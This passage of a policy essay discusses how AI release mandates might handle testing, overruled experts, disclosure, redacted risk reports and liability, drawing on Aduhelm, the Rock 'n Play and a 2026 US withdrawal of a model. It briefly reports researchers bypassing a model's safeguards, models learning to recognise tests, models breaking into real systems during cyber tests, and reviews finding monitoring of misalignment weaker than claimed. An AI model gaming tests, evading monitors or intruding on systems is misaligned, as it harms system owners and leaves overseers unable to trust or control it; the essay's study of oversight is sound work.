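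A limited release can give evaluators more time without keeping the model from everyone. They could let a few hundred vetted organisations use it while they finish testing, provided that vetting reduces the hazard still under investigation. Vetting does little to stop a model from attacking outsiders on its own initiative.

### Overruling the experts: Aduhelm

Sometimes the evaluators finish in time and an official overrules them, as happened at the FDA with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later data showed slightly slower decline among patients on the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other.

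In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee of outside experts to review the evidence. One member thought that the favourable trial, viewed alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked, eight disagreed and two were uncertain. The committee then voted on whether, given the other evidence, the FDA could reasonably treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

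The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021, the last day of an extended deadline. It used a different route, accelerated approval, which requires only that a drug for a serious disease affect something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted that as enough. It had not asked the committee about this route. Three members resigned over the approval, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

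Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and in April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. That December, staff of two House committees reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities". They found that FDA staff had held at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges with Biogen in one year, without properly recording all their contacts. The agency and the company had also written a joint briefing document for the expert committee. The FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route in about three weeks. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm, citing business priorities rather than safety or effectiveness, and sales ended that November.

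Officials can have good reasons to overrule experts. A large trial later found that Leqembi, a drug similar to Aduhelm, modestly slowed decline, which gave some support to the theory that clearing amyloid helps patients. But this did little for the FDA's defence of Aduhelm, because critics could point out that the agency had changed the standard after losing the vote.

The same mistake would be worse for an AI mandate. Suppose that evaluators report inadequate safeguards, a minister approves the model anyway because it helps defenders find software flaws, and criminals then use it to shut down hospitals. People will think the minister ignored a warning. A signed explanation from before the release will help the minister most if it applies a standard already set in law. An official who wants to apply a different standard should first have to ask the evaluators to assess the model against it.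 The same rules should apply to an official who blocks a model that evaluators have cleared.

### American practice in 2026

CAISI's testing agreements are the least coercive part of the American system. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, and the two older ones have been renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's leadership is also exposed to politics. According to Axios, a former Anthropic employee was reportedly pushed out as its director after four days.

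President Trump's order of 2 June added a second system, focused on cyberattacks. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. This period comes before release to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer. The order sets no penalty for refusing and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A White House official said that agencies had finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the administration has not published it.

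The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models and that government officials keep the final decision.

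Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June, a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released the two versions of one model on 9 June, Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners with fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone.

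The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, including one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

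On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners from 26 June. The government cleared it for a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

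The June withdrawal is a useful precedent even though it did not follow a failure, since nobody knew of any serious harm. By Anthropic's account, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Three days later, officials forced Fable 5 off the market over one report of a weakness.

### Does a power to block cost legitimacy?

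People with different politics agree with Conner that the result is a de facto licensing system. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the conservative think tank AEI, describes "an ad hoc licensing regime", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order had made approval compulsory in practice. A former Biden administration adviser told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the system was "almost vibes-based".

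The circumstances made a political motive easy to suspect. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. No evaluator can test for that kind of alignment, and a future official could cite it to justify refusing almost any release.

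The legal tool was also poorly suited to the problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the law has not settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Even if it does, the directive covered only foreign nationals, so a developer able to verify nationality could have kept serving every American, including criminals. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the shutdown also cut off allied governments that relied on the models for their own security.

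Without polling from before and after 12 June, nobody can say whether the withdrawal raised or lowered public acceptance of government testing. The critics are mostly policy experts, and Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, so none of this shows that the public objected. Some people may have been reassured to see the government act within days.

Many critics object to the government's discretion over blocking releases, not to the power itself. Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Slovic's finding about a local board with power to shut a nuclear plant also suggests that people can accept this kind of power, though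 they may not feel the same about a cabinet secretary holding it.

Officials with the power to block a release will tend to refuse too often, because they will face hearings if they pass a dangerous model, but if they block a useful one they will rarely hear from the people it would have helped. Time limits and appeals help correct this by forcing officials to defend refusals as well as approvals.

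A legislature could let evaluators extend a test themselves but reserve the power to refuse release for a named official, who would have to cite a hazard listed in the law. The developer would receive the reasons with the order, and a judge with security clearance could examine any secret evidence. The refusal would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the judge extended it. In an emergency, the official could refuse release immediately but would have to give the reasons within 48 hours.

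Under such rules, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. By 14 June it would have had to explain what the bypass let an attacker do that other available models did not. Evaluators could have checked that explanation by running the same prompts on those models, and a judge would have had their results before deciding whether the shutdown should continue past 26 June.

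## Decide what is published before and after a failure

Written reasons for releasing a risky model do little to help an official if nobody outside the agency reads them. A legislature therefore has to decide in advance what evaluators publish, what they may withhold and for how long. If it waits until after a failure, the people involved will have reasons to hide information.

| What to publish | What the public gains | What it costs | What evaluators could delay or redact |
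|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | People can see before release which hazards evaluators will look for | Developers can train for the test, and models can learn to recognise it | Exact questions and scenarios, until evaluators stop using them |
| Results | Outside scientists can check the conclusion | Attackers learn what works | Working attack methods, until the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Dissent among evaluators | People know that a decision was close before anything goes wrong | Evaluators may soften their views, and developers may lean on the dissenters | Names, but not arguments |
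| Conditions of release | Customers and researchers can notice when a developer breaks them | Attackers learn which safeguards the pass depends on | Technical details of the safeguards |
| Models refused or changed | People hear about the hazards that evaluators caught | Developers lose face and reveal unreleased products | Product details, until launch or a fixed date |
| Incidents | Users and other developers can protect themselves | Early reports are often wrong, and some people will copy the attack | Victims' names and any weakness that is still open |

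Most of these conflicts are about timing. Evaluators can announce months ahead which hazards they will test for and keep the questions secret. After an incident, they can release details in stages, as happened with a 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Deciding whether to publish dissent is harder, because people speak more freely in private. But the FDA's outside experts voted on Aduhelm in public, so the public knew at once that the agency had overruled them. A short unsigned minority statement would give the public the same information and expose the dissenters less.

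Evaluators can also keep a report private when a model is released and still prove later what it said. A hash function is standard software that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first. On release day, evaluators could publish the string for their full report. If the model causes a disaster two years later, they can publish the report itself, and anyone can recompute the string. A match proves that nobody has edited the report since release, though not that it was honest or complete. The evaluators should also leave a copy with a court or an auditor, in case they later refuse to publish theirs.

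### Openness lowers acceptance and raises trust

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) found that publishing a product's drawbacks puts people off it, as officials often fear, but also makes people trust the authorities more. They registered their predictions in advance and ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine. Others read one that openly described its features, which were favourable or neutral in some versions and unfavourable in others.

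People who read about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who read the vague message. The vague message did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that hesitation caused by openness is "reason-based". Officials can therefore still answer it with reasons, but people who suspect a cover-up are much harder to persuade.

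Publishing a model's weaknesses trades some acceptance for trust that the evaluator will need after a failure. This trade looks better for AI than for vaccines. During a pandemic, each person who refuses a vaccine may put others at risk, whereas a hospital that reads about a model's weaknesses and waits six months to adopt it may be making a good decision. The evaluator isn't there to maximise sales, so it can accept some lost acceptance. Much of the loss falls on the developer, which will probably lobby for vaguer wording.

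However, Petersen and colleagues measured only reactions to messages, so their results can't show whether trust gained by openness would survive people being injured by the vaccine. The closest test is a smaller one, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022). In it, 328 British adults read either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, then read information that conflicted with it. The confident version led to a larger drop in willingness to be vaccinated, by about a third of a standard deviation, and a larger loss of trust in the government.

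That supports admitting uncertainty before a failure, but conflicting figures about effectiveness are very different from a mass poisoning. Related experiments suggest at least that candour does little damage. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, British adults found a balanced message about COVID vaccines no less trustworthy than a persuasive one, and those who were initially neutral or negative about the vaccines found it slightly more trustworthy. A second experiment, on nuclear power, gave similar results.

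### Letting the manufacturer delay: the Rock 'n Play

American product safety law gives manufacturers a say in what the regulator discloses. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must normally warn a company before publishing anything that identifies its product. The company gets 15 days to comment, and the Commission must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. If the Commission rejects a claim that the information is inaccurate, it must normally give five more days' notice before publishing, and the company can sue to stop publication.

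Companies must also report dangerous defects in their own products, and the law protects those reports more strongly from disclosure. The Commission usually can't release them unless the company agrees, accepts a recall or other remedy, or faces formal legal action. The Commission can publish faster if it finds that public health and safety require it.

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a padded sleeper that held babies at an angle, in 2009. Doctors advise putting babies to sleep on a firm, flat surface, because on a slope they can roll over or slump into a position that blocks their breathing. The public learned of the deaths in pieces:

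| Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The Commission warned that babies had died in inclined sleepers, but named no brand |
| 5 April 2019 | The Commission and Fisher-Price announced ten deaths in the Rock 'n Play since 2015 and told parents to stop using it once a baby could roll over |
| 8 April 2019 | The magazine *Consumer Reports* linked the product to at least 32 deaths |
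| 12 April 2019 | Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers |
| January 2023 | The Commission put reported deaths at about 100, at least eight of them after the recall |

*Consumer Reports* had found some of the deaths in data that the Commission released by mistake, with the product names left in. So the regulator's files already connected the deaths to the Rock 'n Play, and parents learned the number of deaths partly because of that mistake. The recall came four days after the magazine published that number.

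Section 6(b) can't explain the whole delay, since two notice periods add up to less than three weeks and nearly a year passed between the first warning and the recall. Fisher-Price also blamed misuse and other causes for the deaths. But a regulator that expects an argument or a lawsuit over every product it names has good reason to issue general warnings instead. A parent who owned a Rock 'n Play could easily have read the 2018 warning without realising it applied. Nobody knows how many babies an earlier warning would have saved.

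There is a reasonable case for hearing the company before publishing. A baby can die in a product without the product having caused the death, and a false accusation can ruin a firm. AI incidents will be at least as confusing, because a user may misremember what a model wrote or fake a screenshot. A mandate could give the developer 48 hours to correct errors and point out security risks, and then let the regulator publish with or without the developer's agreement. The regulator can print any remaining objection next to its own account.

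### The FDA publishes its refusals

The FDA recently began publishing the letters it sends companies when it declines to approve a drug, which list the problems it found. It had kept these letters confidential for decades, so companies could describe them to investors and patients however they liked. In 2015, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 letters with what the companies had announced. The announcements contained 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one of the corresponding announcements did.

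In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, a flattering selection because most were about drugs it later approved. In September 2025 it added 89 letters, including some about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and personal information from the letters.

An AI evaluator has even more to gain from publishing refusals, because people can only credit it with the catches they hear about, as the Bayes example showed. A letter would name the hazard, describe how evaluators found it and list what the developer changed before trying again. Outside scientists could then judge whether the hazard was real, making it harder for an evaluator to exaggerate its record. The letters have to cover both models that never reach the market and those that pass on the second attempt, or people will see only the successes.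 There is no evidence yet that the FDA has gained trust by publishing its own letters.

### When the reviewer sees more than the public

AI developers keep far more from the public than drug companies do. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them report their evidence and conclusions. The main evaluator so far is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

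A review from October 2026 shows why that access matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the report to assess, for METR, Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

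Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they checked the company's reasoning but not its underlying data.

The wording of a public report can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of another passage in the same risk report, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic stated in the public version that AI made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. "Not yet two"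 and "roughly two" both summarize 1.97 accurately, but a legislator would react to them differently.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying the same question, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

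Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December because the missing details could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the text did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

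Both have a point. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing a method for speeding it up is a bad idea, regardless of Anthropic's profits. But that only justifies withholding the method from people who would use it. A mandate can still require full disclosure to the regulator and a small group of legislators, as many countries already do with intelligence matters.

### How a reviewer can vouch for a redacted report

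METR's practice over the past year provides most of the parts for a legal procedure.

1. The reviewer reads both versions. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
2. The reviewer forms a view from the full version, then asks whether someone who had only the public version would reach the same one.
3. The reviewer publishes a statement about the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states that nothing else redacted was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.
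4. If a redaction does matter, the reviewer describes the kind of evidence that is missing. For the November assessment, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

The developer must not be able to block that statement. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but Anthropic could still decide on its own to redact any non-public information. A mandate should give that decision to the regulator, limit it to grounds listed in the law and set an expiry date for each redaction. Trade secrecy might justify redacting details of how a safeguard works, but the regulator should never allow a developer to hide how often it failed.

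How much the public should believe a reviewer depends on how readily that reviewer objects. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the redactions hide something that would change the conclusion. A good reviewer would object in 80% of such cases, and would wrongly object to 5% of sound reports. (These figures are invented.) If the reviewer endorses the report, the chance that it is misleading becomes

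P(misleading | endorsed) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

If a timid reviewer objects to only 30% of misleading reports, a report they endorse still has a 24% chance of being misleading. Even a good reviewer's endorsement is less reliable if the developer can block an unfavourable review and try another reviewer. With three good, independent reviewers, the developer has a 49% chance of getting at least one endorsement for a misleading report, and a reader who sees only the favourable review should put the chance that the report is misleading at about 17%. Registering each review publicly before it begins prevents this, because people would notice if a review was never published.

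Reviewers also have reasons to hold back criticism. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust every scientific judgement as well. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and other developers can't learn about safety methods they could copy. On this view, a statement vouching for redactions is a fallback, and a weak one when most of the important evidence is missing.

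Preparing evidence for an outsider can uncover problems even before the outsider reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August because, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they came across a set that the first search had missed.

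### A testing framework that nobody can read

The US administration has kept even the rules of its testing secret. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed while they implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. On 4 August, the White House showed its testing framework to a handful of companies and told them it would not release the document. Semafor reports that officials still planned a public event to promote the framework. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release it.

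Some of what is known comes from leaks. Sources told Axios that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model within its scope (*Scoop*, 2026). Protect Democracy has sued four agencies, alleging that they have shared almost nothing about how the reviews work, who takes part or what law authorises them, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that secret testing rules violate the rule of law.

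The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests classified. Hostile states could learn from them which abilities American officials fear most, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But neither reason applies to the list of covered models, the legal basis for the reviews or the name of the official who decides. The Federation of American Scientists also wants the government to publish its criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models.

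Secrecy causes practical problems even before a failure. Companies that the White House has not briefed may stay out of a voluntary scheme because they don't know what they would be joining. After a failure, secrecy would do much more harm. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid next month, outsiders could not tell whether the government had tested the model, whether the tests covered power grids, or whether an official had read a warning and approved the release anyway. People would have to guess whether the mistake was honest or concealed, and the administration's opponents would supply many of the explanations.

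### Whether disclosure is enough

Some people would make disclosure the main duty and leave compulsory testing for later. AEI favours this approach and argues that disclosure still holds developers to their safety commitments. Under this approach, breaking a published promise has legal consequences, and officials don't have to know in advance which tests will matter. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues add that governments may lock in bad rules by acting early, or leave people exposed by waiting. Disclosure produces the evidence that later rules will need, without giving officials the power to hold back a competitor's product or punish a company that has fallen out of favour.

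But a company that writes its own account decides what goes into it. The drug companies in Lurie's comparison left out 86% of the points the FDA had made in its letters. The public may have no such letter to check an AI developer's account against. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one when summarising how its staff used a model. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. METR had seen non-public material, and someone with only the company's summary would have had little chance of spotting the error.

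Disclosure also works best when readers can protect themselves. A parent who learns that an infant sleeper is dangerous can stop using it, but a patient can't avoid the harm when criminals use an AI model to help shut down a hospital. A law that requires only disclosure would also let a developer release a model with a serious hazard, as long as the developer reported it.

Singer and colleagues also want California to go beyond disclosure, by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models and making sure it hears about serious incidents. A legislature that can pass only a disclosure law today could give a government body the right to see the unredacted evidence from the first day and set a date by which that body must recommend for or against compulsory tests.

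## Decide who pays for harm from a model that passed

Victims of a failure can learn from disclosure what went wrong, but disclosure doesn't replace their lost income or pay for their medical care. The developer, the evaluator or the state could pay, and the choice also affects how carefully each of them works before release. A legislature should decide who pays in advance, because after a disaster each of the three will argue that someone else is responsible.

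### What the developer owes under ordinary law

Injured people can usually sue a developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand defined a reasonable precaution as one that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A developer that took every reasonable precaution owes the victims nothing, even if its model caused the harm.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. A California jury applied this idea in 1958 to Cutter Laboratories' polio vaccine. Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, and American courts often call a design defective only if a safer one was practical, so the two sides end up arguing over much of what they would in a negligence case. Courts also haven't decided whether an AI model counts as a product. In May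 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but the parties later settled.

A compliance defence reduces or removes a developer's liability if it met the legal requirements. In a weak version, a jury may treat compliance as evidence of care, while in the strongest version, passing the required test ends the lawsuit. American law uses each version for some of the products that a single agency approves.

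### Two rulings on FDA approval

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery in 1996. His doctor had inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight. Riegel needed an emergency bypass. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

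The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most thorough device review, which averaged 1,200 hours per application. The 1976 law that created this review forbids states from setting safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The court decided that a duty to pay damages under state law counts as such a requirement, so the Riegels lost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the 8–1 decision bars claims of strict liability and of negligence in design, testing, labelling and marketing to the extent that they go beyond the federal requirements. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's own rules, if state law allows it.

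Justice Antonin Scalia argued for the majority that juries will tend to demand too much safety at the expense of effectiveness, because they see the patient a device has injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had passed the law to protect patients better after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to at least 16 deaths. She noted that Congress had created no other way to compensate patients, and found it hard to believe that it had meant to take away their right to sue without mentioning it.

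A year later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and was given the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by direct injection into a vein. Some of it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use a drip, which nearly eliminates the risk. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, before a reduction for her settlement with the clinic. The trial judge had told jurors they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA rules, but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate.

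Congress had never passed a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices. The court also reasoned that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA permission, and that at least 20 people had suffered similar amputations since the 1960s. The FDA had paid little attention to the choice between injection and drip. It had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially after they went on sale. The justices added that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and give companies a reason to disclose them quickly.

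A frontier model is more like Phenergan than the catheter. A device maker needs FDA permission for any design change that affects safety, but an AI developer can tighten a filter the same day and usually sees signs of misuse before anyone else does. A 30-day test is also a weak basis for immunity. Even for devices, the protection in *Riegel* depends on the full review. The court decided in 1996 that clearance, the shorter review, did not block ordinary negligence and strict liability claims, because clearance mainly checks whether a device resembles an older one. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the shorter review and gave full approval to 32.

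In 1995, Michigan gave drug manufacturers a nearly complete defence against lawsuits over drugs the FDA had approved, unless they had misled or bribed the agency. The law blocked Michigan lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx that could go ahead elsewhere. The state repealed it in 2023, after years of campaigning by people who said it had left them with nobody to sue.

### How a defence changes the decision to test

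Suppose a model has passed every required test, and its developer is considering extra tests that would cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 3% to 1%. The tests would reduce expected harm by $40 million, from $60 million to $20 million, so society would gain if the developer ran them. Whether the developer would gain depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

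| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the tests | Expected cost with the tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $60 million | $40 million | Test |
| Negligence, if a court would call skipping the tests careless | $60 million | $20 million | Test |
| Half of damages barred | $30 million | $30 million | Neither |
| Complete compliance defence | $0 | $20 million | Skip |

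The tests are worthwhile for the developer under full liability, but a pure loss if passing them gives it a complete defence. If the law bars half the damages, the tests save the developer exactly the $20 million they cost, and anything else that weakens the threat of a lawsuit makes them a net loss. For example, if victims could prove which model had harmed them in only 80% of cases, the tests would save the developer $16 million.

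A negligence rule gives the developer the strongest reason to test, because a careful developer isn't liable for the remaining 1% risk, which victims bear instead. If a careful developer and a competent evaluator both missed a problem in good faith, the victims would get no compensation, and the public would learn that nobody who approved the model owes its victims anything.

Even full liability works only if the developer has enough money to lose. A company with assets of $500 million can't lose more than that, so the tests would save it only 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. That is less than they cost, so it would skip them. In this example, a developer needs at least $1 billion at stake to break even on testing. Some of that can be business it would lose if its reputation suffered. Even a developer with a complete legal defence would break even on the tests if a scandal would cost it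 $1 billion in lost business.

Insurance can pay for harm that a developer can't afford to cover, provided that the policy includes that harm. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies. They also want governments to require any frontier developer that sells to the government to have insurance that explicitly covers those risks. An insurer that covers them has its own reason to ask for more testing.

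A serious argument for limiting liability is that a developer pays for the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would be worth $300 million to its users and earn its developer $30 million. If extra tests cost $20 million and expected damages were another $20 million, the developer would lose money by releasing the model, so it would hold it back and users would lose a useful product. A cap on damages deals with this better than a complete defence because it leaves the developer some reason to test. In the example above, the cap would have to exceed $1 billion.

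### Offers of protection to AI developers

A compliance defence can also attract developers to a voluntary scheme. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. Critics objected that these bodies would be selling immunity to developers whose business they competed for.

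The protection appears to have been dropped before the bill became law. Neither StateScoop nor the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) mentions it in describing the final law. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. It also reports that only one of the AI and privacy laws it reviewed from the state's 2026 session, on companion chatbots, lets injured people sue. That law covers children who suffer actual harm and their parents. The others leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general, so most victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

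The early SB 813's offer of a defence in exchange for testing makes some sense when testing is voluntary. If only developers who ran the extra tests received the defence, testing would cost them $20 million and skipping it would cost an expected $60 million. But a mandate already compels developers to take the required tests, so they don't need a defence as an incentive. Offering one would remove their reason to do anything more, including responding to warnings after release.

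Members of Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, offered developers immunity from some lawsuits if they published technical details of their models. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects. The more recent SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions.

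The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, whereas lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive did. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it is due to apply to products placed on the market after that date. Injured people do not have to prove negligence. If a case is too technically complex for them to prove a defect, a court may presume one if they show it is likely. A developer also stays liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a security update.

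Passing a government test is no defence under the directive. A developer can escape liability by showing that the law itself required the feature that made the product defective, which will rarely be true of an AI model. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. If a test misses a hazard, developers will probably cite the pass as evidence that the hazard was undiscoverable, but a single paper describing the hazard, published before the model's release, could defeat that argument.

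The directive leaves large gaps in compensation for the disasters that testing mandates are meant to prevent. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data. If criminals used a defective model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient could claim against the developer, but the hospital could not recover its lost revenue. The criminals' involvement would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective, and no court has yet had to decide under the directive whether a model that helped criminals is defective.

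### When the manufacturer is bankrupt: PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Victims turn to the evaluator when the manufacturer can't pay, as they did after the breast implant fraud at the French company PIP. European law required PIP to have a private certifier, known as a notified body, approve its quality system and the design of its implants. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which first approved the quality system in 1997.

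The approved design specified a medical silicone gel called Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper, unauthorised gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. According to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*, about 300,000 women in 65 countries are believed to have received the implants. A court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

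TÜV has always maintained that PIP deceived it too. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its job was to verify PIP's procedures and that the rules did not require it to test finished implants. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

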